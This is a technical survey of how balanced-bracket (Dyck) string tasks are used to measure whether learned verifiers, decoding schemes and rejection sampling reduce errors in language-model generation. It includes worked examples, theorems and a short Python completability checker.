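# Balanced-bracket (Dyck) tasks as a test of learned verifiers in language-model generation

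## Background: generators, verifiers and balanced brackets

A language model generates text in small pieces, one after another. A verifier is a second model, or an ordinary program, that judges the language model's output, sometimes before it is complete. Researchers combine the two to catch errors that would otherwise stay in the text. Readers disagree about what counts as an error in an essay, which makes it hard to measure how well this works, so some researchers measure it on strings of brackets instead.

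In a balanced string, such as `[()]`, every bracket closes in the right order. The string `([)]` is unbalanced because the round pair closes while the square bracket inside it is still open. The set of all balanced strings is called the Dyck language, after the mathematician Walther von Dyck, and a Dyck task gives a language model the beginning of a balanced string to complete. Most of the evidence on how verifiers affect this task comes from two papers. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on brackets and then trained a verifier to detect its errors. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) reused the first paper's code and studied how a verifier's small errors accumulate over a long string.

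### Generating one token at a time

The pieces are tokens. In ordinary text a token is a word or a fragment of one; in the bracket experiments it is a single bracket. Given the tokens so far (the prefix), the language model, or generator, outputs a probability for every possible next token. A decoder, which is just the procedure that turns these probabilities into text, picks one token, appends it to the prefix and feeds the longer prefix back to the generator. The probability of a whole string is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

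$$P(x_1 \ldots x_n) = P(x_1)\cdot P(x_2 \mid x_1)\cdots P(x_n \mid x_1 \ldots x_{n-1})$$

In *Corrector Sampling in Language Models*, Gat, Shaul and colleagues (2025) call token-by-token generation irrevocable because the model cannot revise a token once the decoder has drawn it, so any error carries over to later tokens.

How much damage that does depends on the text. There is a well-known pessimistic calculation: if each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token output is fully correct only 0.99^100 ≈ 37% of the time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that real models produce many pages that hold together, partly because later tokens often repair earlier ones, and partly because a small number of key tokens carry most of the risk. For prose this seems right. Brackets are less forgiving. After `([`, a decoder may close the square bracket or open another bracket of either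 type, but if it appends `)`, no continuation can make the string valid. At a 1% rate of such fatal errors per token, about 72% of 32-bracket strings would come out balanced. (The risk is uneven here too. Opening a bracket is always legal while there is room left to close it, so most of the danger lies in choosing which bracket to close.)

The decoder has some freedom in how it uses the generator's probabilities, and three settings come up again and again:

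- Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time.
- Temperature sampling draws at random, after dividing the generator's raw scores by a number *t*. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/*t* and rescaling, so a temperature below 1 favours the tokens that were already likely.
- Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, drops the rest and rescales what remains.

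Suppose the prefix is `[(` and the generator gives the four possible next brackets the (invented) probabilities in the second column. If it chooses `]`, no continuation can balance the string.

| Next token | Generator's probability | Greedy | Temperature 0.5 | Nucleus, *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `)` | 0.60 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| `(` | 0.25 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| `[` | 0.10 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
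| `]` | 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

The first two tokens have a combined probability of only 0.85, so the nucleus also includes `[`, but no further tokens. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed this method in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* to remove the many improbable tokens at the bottom of the list. They found that these tokens are unreliable and together receive enough probability to derail a text. Setting *p* to 1 gives plain sampling from the generator, and 0 gives greedy decoding.

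All three settings help in the example, but only because the generator was mostly right. If it gave an incorrect `]` a probability of 0.7 after some unusual prefix, greedy decoding would choose `]` every time, a temperature of 0.5 would make it even more likely, and nucleus sampling would keep it. Fixing that kind of error takes a signal other than the next-token probabilities, which a verifier is meant to provide.

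### What a verifier judges, and where it comes from

An outcome verifier judges a finished string, while a process verifier judges an unfinished one. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI built an early and influential verifier. They trained a generator on school maths problems, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right, and trained a second model to predict the label. On a new problem they again sampled 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest score. This improved performance about as much as making the generator 30 times larger. They also compared a verifier that outputs one judgment at the end of a solution with one that outputs a judgment after every token. The tokenwise verifier learned more slowly but ended up better, even though it was still used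 to rank finished solutions.

A process verifier can estimate either of two easily confused quantities. The first is whether any valid completion of the prefix exists, which is how Botta and colleagues define an ideal process verifier. The second is how likely this particular generator is to reach a valid completion from that prefix. A process verifier that outputs the second quantity is a value function, and Rohatgi and colleagues work with these. For example, the prefix `[(` has a valid completion, so the ideal process verifier outputs 1. But if the generator's next token makes a valid completion impossible 40% of the time, the value of the prefix is at most 0.6.

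Verifiers also differ in whether they are hand-written or learned. A rule-based verifier is a hand-written program, such as a compiler, a set of unit tests, or a script that compares an answer with the answer key. The rule-based process verifier in *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) is a grammar parser that tests whether a partial output can still grow into a valid sentence of a formal language. A learned verifier is a model trained on examples of good and bad outputs, and it is the usual choice where nobody can write the rules down. It outputs a score, which is weaker than a proof. *Verifiers in the Loop* (2026), which deals with translating code between programming languages, points out that a high score on a partial translation cannot certify that the finished program will compile.

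Rule-based verifiers also make mistakes. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based checkers for maths answers. The answers these checkers accepted were correct more than 99% of the time, but on average the checkers rejected 14% of correct answers, typically because the format was unexpected. Learned verifiers recovered many of these, raising the share of correct answers accepted on one dataset from 84% to 92%. With some learned verifiers, however, training a generator to score well made its outputs drift towards patterns that earned high scores without being correct. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that whether a verifier wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects depends more on what it checks and who built it than on its family.

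A short program can check bracket strings correctly every time. Researchers train verifiers for this task anyway because they can use the program to check every output of the learned verifier. The choice was deliberate in *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026), a follow-up to the work of Rohatgi and colleagues. The paper uses hand-written rules as the process verifier for sudoku and a trained network of 3.24 million parameters for Dyck strings, although rules would have worked for both.

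### Using a verifier, and counting the cost

The simplest way to use a verifier is best-of-N, the method Cobbe and colleagues chose, which generates N complete outputs, scores each, and returns the one with the highest score. If each output is valid with probability *q*, independently of the others, and the verifier makes no errors, the chance of returning a valid output is 1 − (1 − *q*)^N. With *q* = 0.3, four attempts raise this chance from 30% to 76%. Real verifiers make errors, and more attempts give them more chances to do so. Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy rise up to about 400 solutions per problem and then fall. They suspected that large sets of solutions start to include wrong ones that the verifier scores highly.

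Best-of-N also wastes computation because it finishes every output, including those that could no longer be correct after three tokens. Block best-of-N avoids some of this waste. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) describe a version in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* in which the decoder samples K candidate blocks of M tokens each, scores the prefix that each block would produce, keeps the best block, and repeats. Scoring these unfinished outputs requires a process verifier. If the block is as long as the whole output, the method is the same as ordinary best-of-N. Mudgal and colleagues reached the same reward as best-of-N with up to ten times fewer candidates.

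The decoder cannot change a block once it has kept it. If all K candidates contain a bracket that makes a valid string impossible, or the verifier gives the highest score to one that does, no later choice can fix the error. Backtracking, which means erasing recently generated tokens and generating them again, addresses this weakness, and both central works on Dyck tasks propose a form of it.

All these methods improve accuracy by generating extra tokens, so a fair comparison needs a common measure of how much each one generates. Botta and colleagues use query complexity, the expected number of calls to the generator. Each call yields one token, so in practice they count the tokens generated, including those the decoder discards. Sampling a 32-bracket string once takes 32 calls. Best-of-4 and block best-of-4 each take 128. A decoder that generates the string once, but erases and replaces four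 brackets along the way, takes 36.

Botta and colleagues defend the measure mainly by pointing out that commercial providers charge by the token. They concede that it can mislead about time, because hardware with spare capacity can generate several candidates in parallel, so best-of-4 can take much less than four times as long as a single attempt. The count also leaves out the computation used to run the verifier, which hardly matters if the verifier is very small but would matter a good deal if it were as large as the generator.

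### The Dyck language and the stack

The experiments use two bracket types, so there are four tokens: `[`, `]`, `(` and `)`. A context-free grammar, a set of rules for replacing a symbol regardless of what surrounds it, defines the balanced strings exactly. There is one symbol, S, and three rules:

- S → nothing
- S → `[` S `]` S
- S → `(` S `)` S

A string is in the Dyck language if applying these rules repeatedly can turn S into that string. For `[()]`, the second rule gives `[S]S`, the third rule applied to the inner S gives `[(S)S]S`, and the first rule deletes every S that remains. No sequence of steps produces `([)]`, because the rules always introduce an opening bracket together with its partner, and whatever ends up between the two is itself balanced.

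The depth of a prefix is the number of opening brackets in it minus the number of closing brackets. Any completion of a valid prefix must add at least that many closing brackets. The total length is fixed in the experiments, so the depth must not exceed the number of positions left.

With a single bracket type, a string is balanced when no prefix has more closing than opening brackets and the depth returns to zero at the end. *An Algebra of Transformers* (2026) starts from the first of these conditions. A counter that tracks depth can check both. This check fails with two types, because `[()]` and `([)]` both go through the depths 1, 2, 1, 0, but only the first is balanced. Counting round and square brackets separately does not distinguish them either, since each string contains one complete pair of each type with the opening bracket first.

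The check must track which brackets are open and the order in which they opened. It can do this with a stack, a list in which items are added and removed only at the top. The program reads the string from left to right and puts each opening bracket on the stack. At a closing bracket, it looks at the top of the stack. If the bracket there is of the same type, the program removes it and moves on. If the type differs or the stack is empty, the string is invalid. The stack must also be empty at the end of the string. The table shows the check on both strings, with the top of the stack on the right.

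| Step | Reading `[()]` | Stack | Reading `([)]` | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `[` opens: add it | `[` | `(` opens: add it | `(` |
| 2 | `(` opens: add it | `[(` | `[` opens: add it | `([` |
| 3 | `)` matches the top `(`: remove it | `[` | `)` does not match the top `[`: invalid | |
| 4 | `]` matches the top `[`: remove it | empty | | |

After two steps, the second string could still have been balanced, since `([` can be completed as `([])`. The third token made that impossible, and the check identifies that token. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) uses the same procedure, with four bracket types, to test language models as verifiers. The model receives a written-out stack check and has to find the first step that contains a mistake.

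### The question for the experiments

Balanced-bracket tasks test whether adding a learned verifier during generation lowers the share of invalid strings, and whether it still does so when the prompts (the prefixes that the generator has to complete) are unfamiliar. Unfamiliar prompts are the more important test, because a generator that has seen plenty of similar strings in training makes few errors for a verifier to catch.

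An out-of-distribution prompt is one of a kind that was rare in a model's training data. The generator and the verifier have different training data, so a prompt can be out-of-distribution for one but not the other. Botta and colleagues trained their generator on strings made up mostly of round brackets and then prompted it with prefixes made up mostly of square ones. Such prefixes were rare in the generator's training data but not in the verifier's, which came from prompts of the same kind. An improvement in that setting is therefore evidence that a verifier can help a generator on prompts like those the verifier was trained on. Prompts that are new to both models are a harder test, since the verifier may then go wrong in the same places as the generator.

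## What bracket matching isolates, and what it leaves out

To test a verifier on unfamiliar prompts, an experimenter has to know which prompts are unfamiliar. This is nearly impossible with a model trained on a large part of the internet, since a question that looks odd may well be in the training data along with its answer. Botta and colleagues also point out that such data mixes many kinds of structure, so when a new method raises a benchmark score, it is hard to tell which part of the method helped with which structure. With brackets, the experimenter writes the program that produces the training strings, and can change one setting to get prompts of a kind that was rare in training while keeping the same rule for a correct answer.

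Errors are also easy to find. A process verifier learns from incorrect outputs, and it helps to know where each one went wrong. In a maths solution, somebody has to read the working line by line to find the first bad step, and two readers may pick different steps. For brackets, the stack check and a count of the positions left are enough to find the first error, so the experimenter can label every prefix with certainty as completable or not. This rules out labelling errors as the cause when the verifier misjudges a prefix.

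When a model closes a bracket, the only correct choice is the partner of the bracket on top of the stack. In ordinary text, a word that differs from the reference answer may be just as good. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, used the fact that each closing bracket has one correct answer to score their models. They cut a string just before a closing bracket and checked whether the model predicted that bracket. Opening brackets remain a free choice, so many different strings are valid. With two bracket types, there are about 2.3 trillion balanced strings of 32 brackets, far too many for a small model to memorise. Only about one in eight million of all strings of that length is balanced, so random guessing would rarely produce one.

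The task also requires memory. The strings `[()()()()` and `(()()()()` end in the same eight tokens, but closing the outer bracket takes `]` in the first and `)` in the second. A model that uses only those eight tokens cannot tell the strings apart. English has similar dependencies. In "the keys that my brother left in the car are missing", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", even though the clause between them has its own singular subject, "my brother".

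### The Chomsky–Schützenberger theorem

Papers on Dyck languages often cite a theorem that Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger published in 1959. It concerns context-free languages, the ones that replacement rules like those for S can generate. For every such language *L* there is a Dyck language *D* with some number of bracket types, a regular language *R*, and a substitution *h* such that

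$$L = h(D \cap R)$$

One can produce any context-free language by taking balanced strings, keeping those that belong to a regular language, and replacing each bracket with a fixed piece of text, which may be empty. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise.

Even-length palindromes, for example, can be made from balanced strings of two bracket types in which every opening bracket comes before every closing one, such as `[()]` and `[[()]]`. Replacing every square bracket with *a* and every round bracket with *b* turns these two strings into *abba* and *aabbaa*. Doing the same to all such strings gives every even-length palindrome in those two letters.

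The theorem justifies treating brackets as the core case of nesting. The pattern *R* needs only finite memory and the substitution needs none, so any unlimited memory a context-free language requires is for matching brackets. But a network that handles brackets won't necessarily handle the rest. A model reading a palindrome such as *abba* from left to right has to work out where the second half begins, because nothing marks the middle. Bracket training gives it no practice at this, since every bracket shows whether it opens or closes.

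The theorem also doesn't cover learning. It relates sets of strings to one another, but a network trained on a finite sample may learn a different rule that happens to fit the sample. The verifier experiments also fix the length at 32, which makes the set of strings finite and therefore regular, so a very large machine with fixed memory could in principle do the whole task.

### What networks can represent, and what they learn

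A network can fail on brackets because no setting of its weights would work, or because one exists and training does not find it.

In *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) worked on the first possibility for recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and have a fixed-size memory. Because such a memory cannot hold an unlimited stack, they allowed at most *m* brackets to be open at once, with *k* bracket types. A full stack can then take *k*^*m* forms. Each requires a different sequence of closing brackets, so any correct memory must distinguish them all, which takes *m* log₂ *k* bits. Their construction comes within a constant factor of this minimum. For an LSTM, a common kind of recurrent network, it needs 3*m*⌈log₂ *k*⌉ − *m* memory units. With 100,000 bracket types and a depth of 3, which natural sentences rarely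 exceed, that is 150 units, compared with about 10^20 for a construction with one unit per possible stack. For a string of 32 brackets with two types, which can reach a depth of 16, the formula gives 32 units.

By this definition, a network generates the language if it gives every token of every balanced string at least some fixed probability ε, and gives at least one token of every unbalanced string a probability below ε. Forbidden tokens can keep a little probability, so a network that meets the definition can still make errors under plain sampling unless the decoder refuses tokens below the threshold.

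Most current language models, and the generator that Botta and colleagues trained, are Transformers. At each position, a Transformer uses attention, a weighted mix of information from earlier tokens, rather than a running memory. Hahn proved in 2020 that a simplified Transformer, in which each position attends to a single other position, cannot recognise Dyck strings of unlimited depth. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) showed that this obstacle disappears when depth is limited, by constructing a two-layer Transformer with ordinary attention that generates bounded-depth strings. The first layer computes the depth at every position by counting brackets, and the second uses the depths to find the most recent unclosed bracket. The construction needs slightly more numerical precision as strings get longer, because otherwise different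 positions would become indistinguishable.

Transformers learn bracket matching well on short or shallow strings. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained four-layer Transformers on strings of different lengths, counting a length as solved if at least one of five runs got 90% of the test sequences entirely right. The models solved every length up to 256 when nesting depth was capped at 4, but only up to 64 without the cap. Strings of 32 brackets are well within both limits, so when a generator of similar size fails on unusual prompts of that length, the more likely cause is what it learned in training.

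Altabaa and colleagues also tested large pretrained models, which failed on long Dyck inputs when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 (2025) solved most of the other tasks but still failed on Dyck. The researchers suspect the answer format caused this failure. It required the model to list the permitted next tokens at every position, so the result is weak evidence about whether GPT-5 could balance brackets.

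Strings longer than the training examples are harder, and accuracy on them depends on details of the network's design. Yao and colleagues found that two standard ways of encoding token position in a Transformer worked poorly on longer strings, while using a single number, the position divided by the length, gave near-perfect accuracy. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) reports better results on longer bracket strings when the network rescales its activations after a layer's main computation. These findings don't apply directly to Botta and colleagues' experiments, because their unfamiliar prompts differ from the training data in their mix of brackets, not in total length.

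Two networks with the same accuracy may also work quite differently inside. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer Transformers on strings with two bracket types and a maximum depth of 4. All of them reached at least 97% accuracy, but most did not attend mainly to the bracket on top of the stack, as one would expect. On one test prefix, the attention patterns of 40 differently initialised models differed from one another almost as much as random patterns would (2.20 on their measure, against 2.85). Even a model that attends equally to every earlier token can solve the task. For a simplified two-layer model, they proved that success depends on whether matched pairs cancel out, so that inserting `()` earlier in the string leaves the prediction unchanged. Penalising violations of this condition during training improved accuracy on strings about 16 times longer than the training ones.

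Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found much more regularity. In their two-layer models, trained with 20 or more bracket types, nearly all the second-layer attention went to the top of the stack. On the harder versions of the task, blocking that link cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by about one point. (Wen's models had only two types to distinguish, which may allow more kinds of solution.) The depth of the string could also be read from the network's activations, but erasing the directions that encoded it barely affected the output, so a network can evidently contain information that has little effect on its output. This is encouraging for verifiers that read a generator's activations, since they may detect signs of an error that don't change what the generator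 produces.

In the study most directly relevant to verifiers, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers to label finished strings of round brackets as valid or invalid. These models were effectively outcome verifiers. Each valid training string was properly nested, and each invalid one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could label every example correctly either by checking the nesting or just by counting. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. When tested on strings such as `())(`, where the numbers match but the order is wrong, some models rejected them, others accepted them, and a small group judged them by the first symbol alone. One-layer models never learned the nesting rule, while deeper ones learned either rule, depending on training settings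 and the random seed.

The split in Li and colleagues' experiment shows that a verifier can score almost perfectly on familiar strings and still have learned the wrong rule. With brackets, an experimenter can construct the strings that expose the error. Li and colleagues made their training data ambiguous on purpose, so the split does not measure how often an ordinary verifier would go wrong.

### Flip-flop strings

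Some errors have nothing to do with nesting. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) isolates one kind with strings that test memory for a single bit. A flip-flop string alternates instructions with bits. The instruction `w` writes the next bit to memory, `i` marks the next bit to be ignored, and after `r` the model has to reproduce the bit most recently written. So `w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0` is valid, but would be invalid if it ended in 1. Liu and colleagues describe the task as a special case of Dyck processing with depth 1.

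Liu and colleagues trained Transformers on strings of 512 symbols in which about 80% of the instructions were `i`. They then tested them on strings with 98% `i`, where the last write can be far back, and 10% `i`, where writes and reads are close together. The Transformers made occasional errors on both, and the errors varied between training runs. A one-layer LSTM made none in any of 100 runs. Across more than 10,000 Transformers, several changes to design or training cut the error rate by a factor of ten or more, but none reliably removed the errors. Training on the rare kinds of string worked best by a wide margin, with no errors detected in 6 of 25 runs. Liu and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test, that such errors explain some of the false statements large language models make about text they are given.

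When a model closes the wrong bracket, it may have lost track of which brackets are still open, or it may have tracked them correctly but retrieved the wrong one. A flip-flop string has only one item to remember at a time, which rules out the first explanation, so flip-flops are better for finding out why a Transformer makes mistakes. They are less useful for studying verifiers, because one remembered bit determines whether each read is correct, which leaves hardly any structure to judge.

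The success of training on rare strings also makes it less clear why a verifier is needed. Anyone who can collect unusual prompts to train a verifier could train the generator on them instead. A verifier is then useful only if it takes fewer resources to train or if the generator can't be retrained.

### What brackets lack

A bracket string has no content beyond its form, so a verifier can check it without knowing any facts or guessing what the user wanted. Checking form is not enough for an essay, which can be grammatical but false, or for a program, which can compile but do the wrong job.

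Bracket strings are also unambiguous, since each closing bracket has exactly one possible partner. In the English sentence "I saw the man with the telescope", by contrast, the last three words may describe the man or the seeing. A variant called Dyck-u, used in *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (2025), is slightly closer to natural language. It adds brackets of unspecified type, and an unspecified closing bracket may close an opening bracket of either ordinary type, much as the verb "slept" goes with a singular or a plural subject. There are then two valid ways to close an ordinary opening bracket, so the scoring method that relies on a single right answer no longer works.

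Bracket matching also leaves out the disagreements people have when they judge essays, because a fixed rule determines whether a string is balanced. A verifier trained on people's judgments of whether an argument is convincing or a summary is fair learns the raters' habits along with whatever they were trying to assess.

Finally, bracket matching scores every string 0 or 1, with no credit for being nearly right. `([)]` would be balanced if its last two brackets were swapped, and `))))` is wrong from the first token, but both score 0. The task therefore cannot test whether a verifier gives the better of two flawed answers a higher score. Rohatgi and colleagues' theory also allows graded rewards, under which a maths solution with a sound method and an arithmetic slip could score between 0 and 1.

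## What a perfect verifier would achieve

If a generator still makes errors with a learned verifier, the verifier may have learned poorly, or the generator and decoder may be limiting performance. Knowing what a perfect verifier would achieve helps separate these explanations. For balanced-bracket tasks, one can write a perfect verifier and calculate its effect exactly.

### The exact process verifier

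The stack check and the limit on depth together give an exact process verifier. Suppose the full string has even length *D*, and the prefix has length *N* and depth *d*. The prefix is completable exactly when

- every closing bracket in it matches the bracket on top of the stack, and
- *d* ≤ *D* − *N*.

A prefix can be completed if and only if it meets both conditions. When it does, closing the open brackets in order uses *d* positions and leaves *D* − *N* − *d*. That number is even, because *D* is even and a prefix's length and depth are either both even or both odd, so pairs such as `()` can fill the rest.

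When the full string has length *D* = 8, the prefix `([(` has depth 3 with five positions left, and it can become `([()])()`. The prefix `([(([` contains no mismatch, but it has five open brackets and only three positions left, so it can't be completed.

In Python the verifier takes ten lines, so a network trained to do the same job is of interest only for how well it learns:

```python
def completable(prefix, D):
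    partner = {")": "(", "]": "["}
    stack = []
    for token in prefix:
        if token in partner:
            if not stack or stack.pop() != partner[token]:
                return False
        else:
            stack.append(token)
    return len(stack) <= D - len(prefix)
```

### Rejecting whole strings or single tokens

The simplest way to use a verifier that never errs is rejection sampling. The decoder generates a complete string, checks it, and starts over if it is invalid. This needs only an outcome verifier. If the generator produces a valid string with probability *q*, the decoder makes 1/*q* attempts on average, which takes *D*/*q* calls to the generator.

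In tokenwise rejection sampling, the decoder draws one token and uses a process verifier to check whether the extended prefix can still be completed. If it can't, the decoder discards only that token and draws again from the same prefix. When the acceptable tokens have a combined probability of *a*, filling the position takes 1/*a* draws on average.

For example, with one bracket type and length 6, a generator that independently picks `(` or `)` with probability 1/2 at each step can produce 64 strings, all equally likely. Five of them are balanced, so whole-string rejection needs an average of 64/5 = 12.8 attempts of six tokens each, or 76.8 calls.

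With tokenwise rejection, each position is either free (both brackets are acceptable) or forced (only one is). A free position takes one call, and a forced one takes two on average because half the draws are wrong. Suppose the decoder produces `(()())`. The first position is forced because there is no open bracket to close. The next three are free. After `(()(`, two brackets are open and two positions remain, so the last two are forced. The string therefore takes 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 calls on average. Each free position halves the string's probability, so `(()())` has probability 1/8.

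| Valid string | Free positions | Average calls | Probability under tokenwise rejection | Probability under whole-string rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `((()))` | 2 | 10 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| `(()())` | 3 | 9 | 1/8 | 1/5 |
| `(())()` | 3 | 9 | 1/8 | 1/5 |
| `()(())` | 2 | 10 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| `()()()` | 2 | 10 | 1/4 | 1/5 |

The decoder uses 10 calls three quarters of the time and 9 otherwise, averaging 9.75. It never produces an invalid string, and it does about an eighth of the work. But the probabilities have changed, which matters for some purposes, as discussed below.

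Both counts apply when each call returns one sampled token, as Botta and colleagues assume in their theory. A decoder that can read the generator's probabilities can instead set those of forbidden tokens to zero, rescale the rest and draw once. This method, called masking, takes six calls here and gives every string the same probability as tokenwise rejection does.

### How much the verifier saves

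In Proposition 1 of their paper, Botta and colleagues compare whole-string and tokenwise rejection in an extreme case. The generator flips a fair coin for each of *D* bits, and the only valid string is all zeros. A whole-string attempt succeeds with probability 1/2^*D*, so rejection sampling takes 2^*D* × *D* generator calls on average. Tokenwise rejection averages two calls per bit, or 2*D* in total. At *D* = 32, whole-string rejection takes about 137 billion calls on average and tokenwise rejection takes 64.

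The proposition assumes a perfect process verifier, a generator with no skill at the task and a single right answer, which is about as favourable to the verifier as a comparison can be. It also compares only two methods, and a program that knew the rule could print the zeros without calling the generator. Rohatgi and colleagues give a more general result for methods that can only draw samples and have finished strings scored, without knowing the generator or the scoring rule beforehand. In the worst case, any such method that gets close to the right distribution needs roughly as many scored strings as whole-string rejection does.

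The gap is similar for brackets if the generator is equally unskilled. For strings of 32 brackets of two types, with all four tokens equally likely at every step, whole-string rejection would take roughly 255 million calls because so few strings are balanced. Tokenwise rejection needs at most 128 calls because at least one of the four tokens is always acceptable.

If a trained generator already completes 90% of strings correctly, whole-string rejection takes about 36 calls for each valid string of 32 brackets. Any method that generates every token needs at least 32, so a perfect process verifier would save at most four calls. Large savings are possible only on prompts where the generator usually fails.

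Tokenwise rejection can even require more generator calls than whole-string rejection. Suppose that in one string out of a hundred, the generator reaches a prefix that can still be completed but assigns a total probability of only 0.001 to the acceptable next tokens. The decoder then draws about 1,000 tokens to fill that position, which adds roughly ten calls to the average string. Whole-string rejection would abandon nearly all of those attempts and start again, adding only about a third of a call on average. Botta and colleagues propose backtracking in such cases, since the generator may do better from an earlier prefix.

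### What is hard without a process verifier

Botta and colleagues also asked whether a cleverer method could work without a process verifier. They define the task as producing a string that satisfies a constraint and has nonzero probability under the generator. Two theorems show that this can be very hard, for different reasons.

In Theorem 1, the difficulty comes from the generator, because validity is trivial to check: a string of *D* bits is valid if it contains an even number of 1s. The generator has a secret string of *D* − 1 bits built into it. It chooses its first *D* − 1 bits by fair coin flips. If they match the secret, it picks the last bit to make the number of 1s even; otherwise, it makes the number odd. Only one valid string therefore has a probability above zero, and finding it means finding the secret. Calling the generator on a prefix shorter than *D* − 1 bits returns a coin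 flip, which gives no information about the secret, and calling it on a wrong guess rules out only that guess.

The theorem gives a lower bound of 2^(*D*−1) on the expected number of calls. This is slightly too high, since trying the candidates in random order takes about half of them on average to find the secret, but the number still doubles with every added bit. The argument assumes that the decoder can learn about the generator only by calling it. Botta and colleagues find this plausible for real models, which often behave unpredictably on long and unusual strings.

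The example's implications for verifiers are less clear. The paper's ideal process verifier accepts a prefix if any valid completion exists, even one the generator would never produce. Any unfinished string of bits can still end with an even number of 1s, so the verifier accepts every unfinished prefix. With this verifier, tokenwise rejection would almost always arrive at *D* − 1 wrong bits and then draw and reject the same last bit forever. A value function would remove this difficulty, since it is above zero only along the secret string.

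The difficulty in Theorem 2 comes from the constraint, and the generator can be as simple as a series of coin flips. Each of the *D* positions has a whole-number weight, and a string is valid if the weights at the positions holding a 1 add up to a given target. Checking a string takes only a little addition, but finding a valid one is a form of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. A fast method for every instance would also give fast methods for a very large class of other problems, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. The theorem concerns the worst case, and many instances are easy. For example, dynamic programming solves the problem quickly when the weights are small.

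In the knapsack problem, a perfect process verifier makes generation easy. Suppose the weights are 3, 5 and 6 and the target is 11. The verifier rejects a leading 1, which would select the 3, because 5 and 6 cannot make up the remaining 8. It then guides the decoder to 011. But to reject the leading 1, the verifier had to solve a smaller knapsack problem. The verifier now does the hard computation, which a count of generator calls leaves out.

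*ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examines how close to perfect a verifier can be outside brackets, for program code. It calls a checker for unfinished text sound if it accepts only prefixes that can be completed, and complete if it accepts all such prefixes. A checker can have both properties for constraints that a context-free grammar can express, such as balanced brackets or the syntax of many programming languages. For rules about what a program means, whether a prefix can be completed is undecidable in general, even where a finished program is easy to check. This is difficult partly because an unfinished program can look wrong and still have a valid completion. For example, `1 + myString` adds a number to a piece of text, but it may continue as `1 + myString.length`, which adds two numbers. No checker can be both sound and complete for type checking in a subset of TypeScript,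 so Nagy and colleagues built one that is complete but accepts some prefixes that can't be completed. A final check on the finished program catches those.

### Valid strings in the wrong proportions

In the length-6 example, the generator assigns equal probability to all five balanced strings. Whole-string rejection keeps them equally likely because it discards only invalid strings. Tokenwise rejection produces `()()()` twice as often as `(()())`. Botta and colleagues make the same point in Proposition 2, using strings of *D* coin flips that must contain at least one 0. The verifier accepts every bit before the last, and it rejects a final 1 only if all the earlier bits were 1s. The string whose only 0 is the last bit is then twice as likely as any other valid string.

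The proposition is only that the distribution isn't exactly right, and one string out of a great many coming up twice too often is a negligible distortion. The distortion can be much larger. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu et al., 2026) describes five-bit strings that are valid if they start with 1 or are all 0s. There are 17 of these, so a coin-flipping generator restricted to valid strings should produce `00000` one time in 17. Masking produces it half the time, because the decoder can draw either value for the first bit, and after a 0 it can only draw more 0s.

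With brackets, the distortion grows with length. For the coin-flipping generator and 32 brackets of one type, a row of sixteen pairs, `()()…()`, has 15 free positions, where either bracket is valid, while fifteen pairs inside one outer pair, `(()()…())`, have 29. Tokenwise rejection therefore produces the first string 2^14 = 16,384 times as often as the second, although the generator gave them equal probability.

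This happens because the verifier outputs only yes or no. After the first `(` in the length-6 example, both brackets are acceptable, so the decoder picks each half the time. But three of the five balanced strings continue with `(` and only two with `)`, so the correct split is 3/5 to 2/5. Getting this split right requires a value function. Rohatgi and colleagues show that weighting each token's probability by an exact value function gives the correct distribution.

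Whether it matters that a verifier narrows the generator's output depends on the use. Someone who wants a proof of a theorem needs only one correct proof, and its probability under the generator doesn't matter. Testing a program calls for many different inputs, so a decoder that keeps returning the same few is of little use. On brackets, a decoder that always completed a prompt in the same valid way would score 100% for accuracy, so accuracy alone can't show whether a verifier has narrowed the generator's output.

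A yes-or-no verifier can still help produce the right distribution if the decoder uses it differently. In *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) keep whole-string rejection but record every dead end that the prefix checks reveal, and subtract its probability from later attempts. If the first attempt at a length-6 string begins `())`, the checks show that no valid string starts with `)`, which accounts for half of all probability, or with `())`, which accounts for another eighth. The next attempt avoids both, so its chance of success rises from 5/64 (8%) to 5/24 (21%). The five valid strings remain equally likely because the method removes only invalid ones. On tasks that involved generating software test inputs, a version that recorded only the failures it had produced was in some cases still rejecting over 99% of its attempts after 1,000 samples. With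 the additional prefix checks, the rejection rate fell to between 70% and 95% after 100 samples.

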